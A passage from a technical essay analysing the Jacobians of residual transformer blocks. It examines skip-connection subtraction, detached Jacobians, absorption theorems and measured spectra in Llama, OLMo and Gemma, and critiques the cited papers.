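By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, if multiplying x by any positive number c multiplies f(x) by c to the power p, then Rx = p f(x). Linear functions have p = 1, and so do ReLU networks without constant terms, which is why multiplying the ordinary Jacobian of such a network by its input gives its output exactly. A Pre-Norm branch has p = 0, so Rx = 0.

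Rx need not be zero for a whole sequential block. Because Ax = 0, we have Rx = Mx. The MLP receives x + a(x), and M maps that vector to zero, so Mx = −Ma(x). Lengthening x doesn't change attention's update but makes it a smaller part of the sum, so the direction of the MLP's input changes. If both branches in the example are the function f above, the block's update is (1.525, 0) and Rx is (0.072, 0), about 5% of the update.

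Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 normalise both the input and the output of each branch, so Rx = 0 still holds. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalise only the output. If g is the function before that normalisation, the branch is n(g(x)) and its derivative is n′(g(x)) times the derivative of g. Rx is then usually not zero, because a SwiGLU's gates open or close as their inputs grow, so lengthening x usually changes the direction of g(x) as well as its length. If only the length changed, Rx would be zero. In either case R can't reproduce the update because, leaving aside the learned factors, the update points along g(x) and Rx has no component in that direction.

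### A formula that fails this test

Aubry and colleagues suggest that the vector of the last token in a text approximately follows

x_L = (I + R_L)(I + R_{L−1}) … (I + R_1) x_0

where x_0 is its embedding, x_L is its vector after the last of L blocks, and each R is the block's derivative for that token alone. They use this formula to explain why the stream grows exponentially. If x_0 is an eigenvector of every R with the same positive eigenvalue s, each block multiplies it by 1 + s.

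In a parallel Pre-Norm block, R_1 x_0 = 0, so the formula predicts that the first block adds nothing. In a sequential block, it predicts an update of −Ma(x_0), but the true update is a(x_0) + m(x_0 + a(x_0)). Multiplying by more layers does not fix this, because by the chain rule, the product applied to x_0 gives the rate at which the final vector changes as the embedding gets longer, counting only the token's influence on itself. The proposed eigenvector is also impossible in a parallel block, because the vector entering the block always has eigenvalue 0.

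The exponential growth was measured directly, so it doesn't depend on the formula, but it needs another explanation. It also can't confirm the linearisation, although Aubry and colleagues propose that it does. Their finding that the singular vectors of different layers line up is also unaffected, because it comes from comparing the R matrices with one another, without multiplying them by the stream.

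### The detached Jacobian

A different matrix, the detached Jacobian, does reproduce the update. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) observes that each operation in many transformers equals an input-dependent matrix times the input. In RMSNorm, that matrix is √d/|x| times the identity. In attention, it consists of the attention weights and V. In a SwiGLU, the gate values multiply the linear term W_up u. To compute the detached Jacobian, Golden runs the model on a text, freezes these input-dependent factors at the values they took, and then differentiates. The name comes from the software command that excludes a quantity from differentiation.

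Freezing does not change the skip connection, so the detached Jacobian of a block is again the identity plus a matrix R⁺. For a single token, R⁺x is exactly the update, and the product formula above becomes correct with R⁺ in place of R. Longer texts require an additional matrix for each earlier token.

In the two-dimensional example, freezing |x| at 5 gives R⁺ = W/5 = [[0, 0.2], [0, 0]]. The table compares the two matrices' predictions for the first entry of the update.

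| Quantity | True value | From R | From R⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update at (3, 4) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Change in the update when x moves to (3, 4.5) | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.1 |
| Change in the update when x doubles to (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

R⁺ gives the update exactly, but it predicts three times the actual effect of a small perturbation and wrongly predicts that doubling the input doubles the update. R predicts the effects of the perturbation and the doubling correctly, or nearly so, but does not give the update itself. Jaca and colleagues found evidence that ordinary derivatives describe small perturbations well in a real model. When they varied the initial size of a perturbation to a token, its size in the middle layers grew as the initial size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. A linear response would give an exponent of exactly 1.

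Golden tested the detached Jacobian on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. With 64-bit arithmetic, it reproduced the output vector with a relative error below 10^−13, while the ordinary Jacobian did not come close. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), included a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and reported errors of about 10^−6 with 32-bit arithmetic and 10^−3 with 16-bit. The error falls as the arithmetic gets more precise, as rounding error does.

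We learn little about the model from such a small error, because the algebra guarantees that R⁺ reproduces the output of any model whose linear layers have no constant terms. The test mainly checks the code. A SwiGLU also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and Golden freezes the gate. Freezing W_up u and the sigmoid inside the gate instead would give a different matrix with exactly the same output. Any claim about the structure of R⁺ therefore depends partly on which quantities are frozen.

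Golden's main finding is that the detached Jacobian of a whole model has very low rank. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. But a matrix can have a stable rank near 1 and still have many small nonzero singular values. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.1 also has a stable rank of 1.01.

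The leading singular vectors often correspond to sensible words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions correspond to words including "most" and "first", and the leading input directions correspond to "bridge", "Marin" and "is". The vectors for the early layers don't correspond to anything intelligible.

Golden also computed a matrix for each individual layer and found a large peak in stable rank near the end of the network. When the matrix includes the skip connection, such a peak can just mean that the branch is weak, because the identity has the largest possible stable rank, d. Golden avoided this problem by also computing separate matrices for the attention and MLP outputs before the skip connection is added.

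In a pilot experiment, Golden computed a detached Jacobian in a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of another text, and mixed the result into that text's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as validation that the matrix captures real semantic representations. Golden published one example from each of three models, without comparing the method to the usual one of adding a fixed vector. If the matrix is close to rank one, it turns almost any input into a multiple of the same vector, so the two methods may have much the same effect.

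Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed, but argues that this matters less for language models because they only receive the embeddings of actual tokens. That is a fair point about a whole model, but it doesn't help with a single layer deep in the network, whose input varies with the entire preceding text.

### Copying and mixing in attention heads

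The value path contains a matrix V that doesn't depend on the input, so researchers can study it without running the model. Elhage and colleagues combined each head's V with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. The result describes how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own scores, which is a sign that the head copies tokens. To get one number per head, they divided the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copied a significant amount.

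This test must be run on the branch without its skip connection. An eigenvalue of −0.3 for V suggests that the head suppresses what it attends to, but adding the identity would change it to 0.7. The test isn't conclusive because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the eigenvectors need not be orthogonal, so a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens when the head attends to them. V also leaves out the pattern path, so it describes what a head moves between tokens but not when.

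Comparing how much a token's new vector depends on that token and on other tokens requires including the skip connection. Suppose a token gives 90% of its attention weight to other tokens. If the skip connection carries a vector of length 10 and the attention output has length 1, most of the new vector still comes from the token itself. Researchers used to measure mixing between tokens from the attention weights alone. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extended the analysis to the whole attention sublayer, including the skip connection and normalisation, and found that mixing affects the representations less than earlier work had assumed. For derivatives, the comparison should use J rather than J − I, because subtracting the identity removes most of a token's influence on itself but none of its influence on other tokens.

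### Measurements of the branches in GPT-2

The most direct measurements of separate branch derivatives come from Vo and Tong's 2025 workshop paper, *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*. They computed the attention and MLP Jacobians of the 12-layer GPT-2 for the last token of sentences from Shakespeare, including normalisation but leaving out the skip connection. The largest singular value was high in the first and last layers and typically between 15 and 45 in the others. Vo and Tong interpret this as three phases of computation: feature extraction, gradual refinement and preparation of the output.

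The normalisation derivative offers a simpler explanation for the first layer. No block has added anything to the stream before it, so |x| is probably small and n′(x) large. The description of the middle layers as gradual also fits poorly with the numbers. If the largest singular value of a branch's derivative is 15, Weyl's bound implies that the sublayer stretches some perturbation by a factor of at least 14. The update may be small compared with the stream even though its derivative isn't small compared with the identity.

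Vo and Tong also report that attention concentrates its effect in fewer directions than the MLP. They divided the second-largest singular value by the largest and found a higher ratio for attention. But a higher ratio means that the second direction is closer in strength to the first, which suggests that attention's effect is less concentrated than the MLP's. The ratio also uses only two of several hundred singular values, so it gives little information about how the rest are distributed.

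### Activation spectra inside the MLP

Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, studied the MLP's activations instead of its derivative. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-style models with between 71 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and recorded the hidden neurons' activations before and after the nonlinear function. At both points, they computed the covariance matrix over all tokens in a batch and examined its eigenvalues, which measure how much the activations vary in each direction. They summarized the eigenvalues partly with the participation ratio, which is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and equals the number of neurons when the variation is spread evenly across all directions.

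Before the nonlinear function, a few directions held most of the variance. After it, the participation ratio was higher and the leading directions were less dominant throughout training. In GPT-2, the effect settled sooner with ReLU, but GELU, which is smoother, eventually spread the variance over more directions and gave better predictions. With some optimisers, the variance had collapsed into a few directions and the nonlinear function spread it out again, while with others the variance was already well spread and the function only refined the spectrum.

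A covariance spectrum combines the effects of many inputs, while M describes the response at one, so this result does not imply that M has high rank. Take two ReLU neurons that receive z and −z, where z follows a normal distribution. Before the ReLU, the activations lie on a line and the participation ratio is 1. Afterwards, they lie on two perpendicular half-lines and the ratio is about 1.64. The variance spreads because different inputs activate different neurons, but only one neuron is active at any given input, and the derivative has rank one both before and after the ReLU. In addition, Jha and Reagen measured the hidden layer before W_out, so their spectra do not show how many directions of the residual stream the MLP changes.

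## Whether the identity is the right matrix to subtract

Subtracting the identity assumes that a block really consists of a skip connection and a branch. But any function F(x) equals x + (F(x) − x), so even a layer built without a skip connection can be split this way. If a plain layer could compute exactly what a residual layer computes, the split would only reflect how the designer wrote the layer. Whether a plain layer can do this depends on the nonlinear function and on normalisation.

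### Whether an MLP can absorb its skip connection

Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, asked whether a plain MLP can equal x + MLP(x) for every input x when both MLPs have the same number of hidden neurons. They considered MLPs without biases, the constant terms that some models add before or after the nonlinear function. They proved that this is impossible, whatever the weights, for the gated MLPs in most current language models, such as SwiGLU and its GELU-based relative GeGLU.

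A SwiGLU neuron computes SiLU(a·x) times b·x, where a and b are its gate and input weights. Near zero, SiLU(z) is about z/2, so the neuron's output is about half the product of a·x and b·x. Halving a small input therefore cuts the output of the whole MLP to about a quarter. Suppose, for contradiction, that x + MLP₂(x) = MLP₁(x) for all x. Then x equals MLP₁(x) − MLP₂(x), so halving a small x would have to cut x itself to about a quarter, which is impossible.

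This argument holds for any number of neurons, so extra width doesn't help. Depth doesn't help either. At x = 0, the Jacobian of a gated MLP is zero, and adding a skip connection makes it the identity. By the chain rule, the Jacobian there is also zero for a stack of plain gated MLPs and the identity for a stack of residual ones.

The proof also works for any nonzero matrix M in place of the identity, so the split is unique. If Mx + MLP(x) and M′x + MLP′(x) were the same function, then (M − M′)x would be a difference of two gated MLPs, which the proof rules out unless M = M′. For these layers, the function therefore determines the skip connection, which can be recovered from the Jacobian at zero.

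In an MLP without gates that uses ReLU or GELU, reversing the sign of a neuron's input weights changes its output by a linear function of the input, because both activations satisfy σ(z) = z + σ(−z). Reversing the right neurons can therefore make up for a missing skip connection. For example, x − ReLU(x), where x is the skip term, equals −ReLU(−x), which has no skip. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so both expressions keep negative entries and set positive ones to zero.

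Mijoski and Karbevski proved that, apart from degenerate weights, absorption at equal width is possible only if some set S of neurons satisfies

W_down[:, S] W_up[S, :] = −I

The left side multiplies the output weights of the neurons in S by their input weights. This gives d² equations, which randomly drawn weights satisfy with probability zero. However, a plain MLP can almost always absorb the skip with d extra neurons, but almost never with d − 1. Adding d neurons to a typical MLP with 4d neurons makes the hidden layer 25% wider.

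The same sign reversal creates an ambiguity even when absorption fails. Reversing any set S of neurons gives

x + W_down σ(W_up x) = (I + W_down[:, S] W_up[S, :]) x + W_down σ(W′_up x)

where W′_up is W_up with the rows in S reversed. An MLP with N neurons therefore has 2^N equally compact descriptions as a linear skip plus a branch. The designer built the one with the identity, but a researcher who analysed another would get a different branch derivative for the same layer.

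### Biases, normalisation and real inputs

The theorem concerns exact equality for every input. Two different blocks can still approximate each other arbitrarily closely, and Mijoski and Karbevski point out that deep plain networks can approximate any target once each hidden layer has at least d + 1 neurons.

Leaving out biases matters because a SwiGLU neuron with a nonzero gate bias and zero gate weights has a constant gate, which makes the neuron linear. With such biases, d extra neurons are enough to reproduce the skip connection exactly.

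The theorem also doesn't cover normalisation, but for a Pre-Norm branch a simpler argument gives the same result. If x + f(x) = g(x) for two Pre-Norm branches f and g, doubling x would add x to the left side and essentially nothing to the right, because the length of x has almost no effect on either branch. The argument still holds with biases, and it holds for attention if we double every token's vector. So the skip in a Pre-Norm transformer belongs to the function.

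Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, reached a related result while studying whether two networks that solve the same hard task must have the same internal structure. Their Proposition 15 shows that a part of a branch can move into the skip connection, without changing what the layer computes, only if it has the form Lx + c for a fixed matrix L and vector c. This holds for all weights outside a set of measure zero. Moving such a part changes the skip matrix from I to I + L and the branch's derivative from R to R − L.

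Normalisation rules out most moves of this kind. Reversing a neuron in a Pre-Norm branch leaves a term that is linear in the normalised vector n(x), and such a term is generally not linear in x. Yamins and Nayebi give one exception, which requires exact tuning of the weights. LayerNorm removes the mean, so adding the same constant to every entry doesn't change its output. If a neuron writes exactly along this all-ones direction, a shift in the residual stream can compensate for reversing it. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that training avoids the exceptional set, and the measure-zero result for ReLU and GELU has the same gap.

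The split is also less clear in practice than these proofs suggest, because they compare functions on all possible inputs, while the vectors that reach a given layer may all have roughly the same length r. If so, n(x) is approximately √d x/r, and a part of the branch that is linear in n(x) is almost linear in x, so it could be moved into the skip with only a small error. If the lengths varied by 5%, for example, the error would be about 5% of the part moved.

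### Training gives the branch its own identity component

Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, found that trained branches themselves contain a multiple of the identity. The trading firm Jane Street had published a puzzle in which people had to reassemble a residual network from its shuffled weight matrices. The network had 48 blocks, and its vectors had 48 entries. Each block had an input matrix W_in, a ReLU and an output matrix W_out.

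When W_out and W_in came from the same block, the product W_out W_in had mostly negative diagonal entries. Its trace was between −13.5 and −7.4 in every block, so the diagonal entries averaged between −0.28 and −0.15. Park divided the absolute trace by the Frobenius norm and got 1.76 to 3.28 for correct pairs and at most 0.58 for wrong ones, which was enough to recover all 48 pairs. A network that Park trained from scratch on the same data had the same pattern.

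If S is all the neurons, absorbing the skip connection would require an average diagonal entry of −1. Training moved the average toward −1 but left it well short.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found the pattern in six families of language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Using Park's ratio, they paired the MLP matrices of every block correctly, whereas in randomly initialised models they got at most 4% right. They also ran several controls:

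- They trained 24-block residual networks on CIFAR-10 from seven kinds of random starting weights. Pairing accuracy was at most 2.1% before training and above 93% afterwards in six cases. In the seventh, where the blocks ended up contributing almost nothing, it was 13%.
- A 24-layer network without skip connections reached a similar loss, but its pairing accuracy stayed at 3%.
- Shuffling the gradients of W_out between blocks during training weakened the pattern by 68%.

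The comparison without skips is good evidence that the skip connection is necessary for the pattern. The cause is less clear. Park's explanation is that training keeps perturbations from growing. The squared Frobenius norm of J is

‖J‖² = d + 2 tr(R) + ‖R‖²

where tr(R) is the trace of R. If J on average preserves the squared length of random perturbations, then ‖J‖² = d and tr(R) = −‖R‖²/2. So a branch that responds at all must have a negative trace to offset the growth that its response would otherwise cause.

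Thakur and Khoury reject this explanation because trained GPT-2 models have Jacobians 5 to 12 times further from orthogonal than untrained ones. But they divided out the overall size of J, so their measure captures how unequal its singular values are. Park's argument requires only that the average squared singular value be 1, which this measure doesn't test. Thakur and Khoury propose instead that correlated updates to W_in and W_out build up along the identity, and call this a plausible mechanism, not a proven cause. Their shuffling experiment supports a role for such correlations. In another experiment, they added diagonal updates by hand and got a diagonal pattern, but this is weak evidence because the result is unsurprising.

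The identity component is also smaller than Thakur and Khoury suggest. They report an "energy fraction" of 9.4 in small GPT-2 models, but a fraction can't exceed 1. Their formula omits a division by d, which is 384 in these models, so the identity accounts for about 2.4% of the squared norm. This is still far more than we would expect by chance, because the identity is only one of 384² directions in the space of matrices. In Park's smaller network, the share was between 6% and 22%.

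None of these numbers measures R directly. Park found that each neuron was active about half the time. If we assume exactly half and no normalisation, the average R is half of W_out W_in, which gives Park's network an average tr(R)/d between −0.14 and −0.08. In a language model, R also depends on the normalisation and the SwiGLU gates. About 86% of the MLP traces that Thakur and Khoury computed in GPT-2 models were negative, but the trace of R at a given input can have a different sign from the trace of the weights.

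### Subtracting the trace as well

For any square matrix A, the closest multiple of the identity in Frobenius norm is (tr(A)/d) I. Subtracting it from R gives a trace-centred operator:

R₀ = R − (tr(R)/d) I = J − (tr(J)/d) I

R₀ is the same whether it is computed from J or from R, because adding the identity raises tr(R)/d by 1. It would also be the same if the skip connection carried 0.5x or 2x.

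The reason to centre, as with subtracting the identity, is to remove a component that all layers share. Thakur and Khoury wanted to tell from the weights alone whether one model descended from another. In a test on residual MLPs, the trace ratio scored related pairs above unrelated ones only 42% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The centred product W_out W_in separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. In small GPT-2 models, centring reduced the average similarity between independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015, although the uncentred products also separated related from unrelated pairs.

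Centring R removes its mean eigenvalue, tr(R)/d, which contains real information about the layer. If R = −0.2 I, the branch shrinks every perturbation by 20%, yet R₀ is zero. Centring can also distort the condition number. In 4,096 dimensions, the erasure R = −vvᵀ has rank one and an infinite condition number. Centring adds 1/4,096 to every eigenvalue, so R₀ has full rank and a condition number of 4,095. It makes sense to use R₀ to compare the patterns of different layers and to report tr(R)/d next to it. R is the better choice for questions about what the branch does to a perturbation.

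### Which quantities depend on the coordinates

If we change the coordinates of the residual stream by replacing each vector x with Qx, for some invertible matrix Q, the Jacobian J becomes QJQ⁻¹ and the residual operator R becomes QRQ⁻¹. The identity and its multiples stay the same in all coordinates, since QIQ⁻¹ = I. This is a good reason to subtract the identity rather than some other fixed matrix.

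Any such change preserves the eigenvalues, trace and rank. It generally changes the singular values, condition number, effective rank, Henrici departure and self-alignment, unless Q is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform rescaling. For example, if R = [[0, 3], [0, 0]], multiplying the second coordinate by 100 turns the 3 into 0.03. J goes from strongly non-normal to almost the identity, although all eigenvalues of R are still zero.

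In a model without normalisation, this is a serious problem for singular values. Mijoski and Karbevski note that the weights can absorb any invertible matrix Q, as long as every layer, the embedding and the output matrix use the same one. The rewritten model computes the same function with different singular values. Such models exist, and they cite work that removed normalisation from GPT-2 XL and raised the loss by only about 0.03.

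RMSNorm restricts this freedom because it divides by the length of x, which rotations and reflections preserve but other changes of coordinates generally don't. Singular values therefore mean more in a model with RMSNorm. The next weight matrix can absorb RMSNorm's learned factor for each entry, after which any rotation leaves the function unchanged, although Thakur and Khoury argue that this factor rules out most rotations too.

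Unlike the trace of R, its individual entries depend on the choice of basis, so a single diagonal entry is not safe to interpret. Yamins and Nayebi argue that the separate coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, unlike the hidden neurons of an MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each one. They use this to explain why other researchers found that vision transformers match well after a rotation or linear map but poorly coordinate by coordinate.

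Subtracting the identity assumes that the layer's input and output use the same coordinates. If a researcher rescales the input with Q and the output with a different matrix P, the Jacobian becomes PJQ⁻¹ and the skip connection contributes PQ⁻¹. Subtracting the identity would then leave part of the skip in the result. This can happen when someone standardises each layer's activations separately.

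### Skip connections that are not the identity

In some architectures, J − I isn't the derivative of the branch even in the original coordinates. The matrix to subtract is whatever the skip path contributes to J:

| Type of layer | Output | Subtract from J | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm, or normalised branch output | x + f(x) | I | derivative of f |
| Scaled skip | λx + f(x) | λI | derivative of f |
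| Fixed matrix on the skip | Sx + f(x) | S | derivative of f |
| Post-Norm | n(x + f(x)) | n′(x + f(x)) | n′(x + f(x)) times the derivative of f |
| Hyper-connections | H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X) | H_res, acting on whole streams | response of the branch and of the mixing weights |

If the skip connection is scaled by λ, subtracting the identity from the layer's Jacobian J leaves an extra (λ − 1)I. For example, if λ = 0.5 and the branch does nothing, J − I is −0.5I, so the branch appears to cancel half of every perturbation. Trace-centring avoids this error and doesn't require the value of λ, but it also removes the branch's own identity component.

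Post-Norm, the arrangement in the original transformer, normalises after the addition. Suppose again that the branch does nothing, and that x already has the normalised length √d. Then J = I − xxᵀ/d, and J − I looks as if the layer has learned to erase the direction of x, though it comes entirely from the normalisation. Subtracting n′(x + f(x)) fixes this, but the remainder still has the normalisation derivative as a factor. That factor sends one direction to zero, so the remainder doesn't determine the full derivative of f, and differentiating the branch directly is better.

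Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, often four. In the table, each row of X is one stream. H_pre combines the streams into one input for the branch F, H_post distributes the branch's output among them, and H_res mixes the streams on the skip path. For an ordinary skip, H_res would be the identity matrix I.

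Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found in *mHC* that unrestricted mixing can make training unstable. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the product of the H_res matrices across layers amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000. They therefore required H_res to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to 1. Such a matrix preserves the average of the streams and can't amplify the differences between them.

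Subtracting the identity can misattribute the skip path's effect to the branch. With two streams and H_res = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]], the skip path shrinks the difference between the streams by 20%, and J − I includes this shrinkage. Subtracting H_res corrects the error, but it also discards part of what the layer learned, because H_res is trained. J − I is therefore the better choice for studying everything the layer learned, and J − H_res is better for studying the branch. The mixing weights also depend on the input, and their derivatives remain after either subtraction. Excluding them requires holding the weights fixed or differentiating F alone.

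In models restricted by Xie and colleagues' method, the choice of matrix often makes little difference. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined 86 trained mixing matrices and found an average deviation from the identity of 0.046 in layers 0 to 21 and 0.009 in layers 22 to 42. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) also found mixing matrices close to the identity in three variants of the method. Even a small deviation could matter, though, where the branch's derivative is small. *cmHC* (2026) treats the lack of mixing as a defect and restricts the matrices to a smaller set that encourages more exchange between streams. In models trained that way, J − I would be a poorer approximation to the branch's derivative.

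## Spectra measured in trained and untrained language models

Fernando and Guitchounts compared the Jacobian J with the residual operator R = J − I at every layer of three language models. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B each have 32 layers and token vectors of length 4,096. Gemma 4 E4B has 42 layers and vectors of length 2,560. They measured OLMo at training step 0 (random weights), step 471,000, and step 1,413,814 (the end of pretraining).

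They ran each model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages from WikiText-2 and kept the last token's vector at each layer. They fed this vector alone into a copy of the block and computed the exact derivative, which gave 1,000 Jacobians per layer. The condition numbers come from the individual Jacobians, while the eigenvalues and self-alignment come from the average of all 1,000.

### How Llama's layers change with depth

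Llama's median condition number is about a million in layers 0 to 4, falls to between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and rises after that to between 100,000 and a million. The largest singular value is fairly stable across the middle and late layers, so the late rise comes from a decrease in the smallest one and may involve only a few of the 4,096 directions.

In the middle layers, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues of the average J have an absolute value above 1. Each of these eigenvalues is 1 + μ, where μ is an eigenvalue of R, and 1 + μ can have an absolute value of 1 or less only if μ is zero or has a negative real part. So at least 70% of R's eigenvalues are zero or have negative real parts, which fits the negative traces that Thakur and Khoury found in MLP weights. An appendix to Fernando and Guitchounts's paper instead gives a range of 33% to 61% for the share above 1, without naming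 a model. If that range applies to these layers, the lower bound of 70% could fall to 39%.

The main trend with depth concerns non-normality. The table shows the two ends of each range for Llama.

| Quantity | Early end | Late end |
|---|---|---|
| Self-alignment of J | 0.04 (layer 2) | 0.70 (layer 29) |
| Residual norm ratio, ‖R‖/‖J‖ | 0.963 | 0.518 |
| Divided Henrici departure of J | 0.91 | 0.47 |
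| Divided Henrici departure of R (calculated) | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The last row is calculated rather than measured, by dividing the third row by the second. This works because the divided departure of J equals that of R times the residual norm ratio, and it assumes that the reported endpoints refer to the same layers. If they do, J's divided departure falls by almost half while R's falls by about 4%, and nearly all of the apparent trend towards normality comes from the identity's growing share of J.

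Fernando and Guitchounts reach a similar conclusion from self-alignment. R's self-alignment stays below about 0.20 in every layer, so they attribute the symmetry of the late layers to the skip connection. Their description of layers going from "rotation-dominated" to "near-symmetric" therefore applies to J, while R, the learned part, stays strongly non-normal throughout.

A matrix R with no structure would produce about the same rise in J's self-alignment just by shrinking. If R had independent random entries and the same norm as Llama's R, then according to random-matrix theory, J's self-alignment would rise from about 0.2 to about 0.9 between the two ends of the table. The measured values are lower at both ends, probably because the trained R concentrates its strength in a few directions, where it outweighs the identity.

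Llama's R does have structure, however, because it is further from normal than comparable random matrices. The departure from normality, divided by the Frobenius norm, is about 0.71 for a large matrix of independent random entries and about 0.82 for the product of two such matrices, which is closer to the form of an untrained branch. The calculated values for Llama are above 0.9. R's eigenvalues account for only 11% to 18% of its squared norm, compared with a third for the random product.

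Gemma's early layers are more extreme. Their self-alignment averages 0.005 over the first eight layers and is only 0.0003 at layer 9, while unrelated subspaces would give 64/2,560, or 0.025. The strongest output directions in these layers therefore overlap with the strongest input directions much less than they would by chance. A random rotation would also give about 0.025, so these layers are more like the shear than like a rotation.

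### OLMo before and after training

The untrained OLMo shows which of these patterns exist before the model has learned anything. Fernando and Guitchounts report the average self-alignment of J in three groups of layers:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 |
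| Gemma 4 E4B, trained | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 |

They say in their discussion that the gradient in non-normality is absent at step 0 and emerges during training. The table doesn't support this, because self-alignment already rises with depth in the untrained model, though mostly within the first five layers. Their results section describes the gradient more accurately as a joint product of architecture and training.

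Self-alignment in the first layer of the untrained model is 0.016, exactly what unrelated subspaces would give. If the embeddings start out short, as they usually do, R is much larger than the identity there, so 0.016 is effectively the self-alignment of an untrained R. OLMo normalises each branch's output, so the first block adds updates of a fixed size and makes the stream much longer. R then shrinks relative to the identity and J becomes nearly symmetric, which is why self-alignment rises early. By the last layer, the untrained J has an effective rank of about 4,006, close to the identity's 4,096.

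Training lowers the self-alignment of J in all three groups, most in the middle layers. Either a change in the shape of R or an increase in its norm could cause this. With a random R, the self-alignment of J is 0.95 when the norm of R is about a third of the identity's and 0.65 when it is about 1.3 times the identity's. Growth alone could therefore account for the fall from 0.951 to 0.653.

Other evidence suggests that training also changes the shape:

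- Llama's R is more non-normal than a random matrix or a product of two, as calculated above. There is no untrained Llama in the study to compare it with, though.
- Thakur and Khoury found that the multiple of the identity inside MLP weights is a product of training and is missing from randomly initialised models.
- In OLMo itself, the leading directions of R in neighbouring layers overlap no more than chance at step 0, but more than chance after training.

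The last item is the most direct because it uses R to compare the same architecture before and after training, and making R uniformly larger leaves its singular directions unchanged. Training therefore changed the shape of OLMo's branches, but we can't determine by how much from the self-alignment of J.

### Complex eigenvalues are what we should expect

About 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, in every model and at every layer. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers "route information through coupled rotational modes at every depth".

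However, a random matrix would have nearly the same percentage of complex eigenvalues. *How Many Eigenvalues of a Random Matrix Are Real?* (Edelman, Kostlan and Shub, 1994) proves that a d-by-d matrix of independent normal entries has about √(2d/π) real eigenvalues on average when d is large. For d = 4,096 this is 51, so 98.8% of the eigenvalues are complex. For Gemma's 2,560 dimensions it is 40, so 98.4% are complex. The observed share is, if anything, slightly lower than in a random matrix, and it is the same for J and R.

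The share of complex eigenvalues also doesn't distinguish between the kinds of layer that the study describes. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, yet the late layers, which Fernando and Guitchounts call near-symmetric, have as many complex pairs as the early ones. They counted an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part exceeded one millionth, so 1 + 0.00001i, which turns a perturbation by less than a thousandth of a degree, counts as much as i, which turns it by 90 degrees. We need the angles to find out how much a layer rotates. In the untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues after the first layer are tightly clustered around 1, so the angles are small there even though most of the eigenvalues are complex.

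The angles and sizes of the eigenvalues do change with training. By step 471,000 the cluster around 1 has spread into broad elliptical clouds, and the spectrum keeps changing until the end of pretraining. These changes are better evidence of learned structure than the number of complex pairs, although a larger R would also spread the eigenvalues.

### One token at a time

The single-token setting removes the effect of changing attention weights and also distorts the effects that remain. In a real passage, the last token's attention weight on itself in one head may be 0.05 instead of 1, with the rest on earlier tokens. The value path from the token to itself is then 0.05V for that head, so the single-token setting makes it 20 times too strong.

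The MLP's input also differs. In the running model, the MLP receives the last token's vector plus an attention update gathered from the whole passage, but in the isolated block that update is computed from the last token alone. The gates of a SwiGLU depend on this input, so the derivative is taken at an input the MLP did not receive in the running model. Fernando and Guitchounts's Jacobians are therefore exact for the isolated block, but not quite for the block as it processed the text.

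### Averaging over inputs

The average of 1,000 Jacobians can resemble none of them. Suppose a layer rotates the plane by 60 degrees for half of its inputs and by −60 degrees for the other half. The average of the two rotations is 0.5 I, which is symmetric and halves every perturbation, although neither rotation is symmetric or changes lengths. Some of the contraction in Llama's middle layers could come from this kind of cancellation.

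Averaging the Jacobian over inputs preserves the identity, which is the same for every input, but partly cancels the parts of R that vary. In Llama, where the residual norm ratio is below 1, the average Jacobian therefore exaggerates the identity's share. If R varies more between inputs in late layers than in early ones, averaging also exaggerates the trend with depth. Comparing the norm of the average R with the typical norm of an individual R would show how much of R cancels.

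### Groups of coordinates

Fernando and Guitchounts also asked whether a layer treats some coordinates of the residual stream differently from others. They measured the correlation between each pair of coordinates across the 1,000 passages, linked each coordinate to the 20 it correlates with most strongly, and used an algorithm to divide the network into communities. They call a coordinate with links to several communities a boundary unit.

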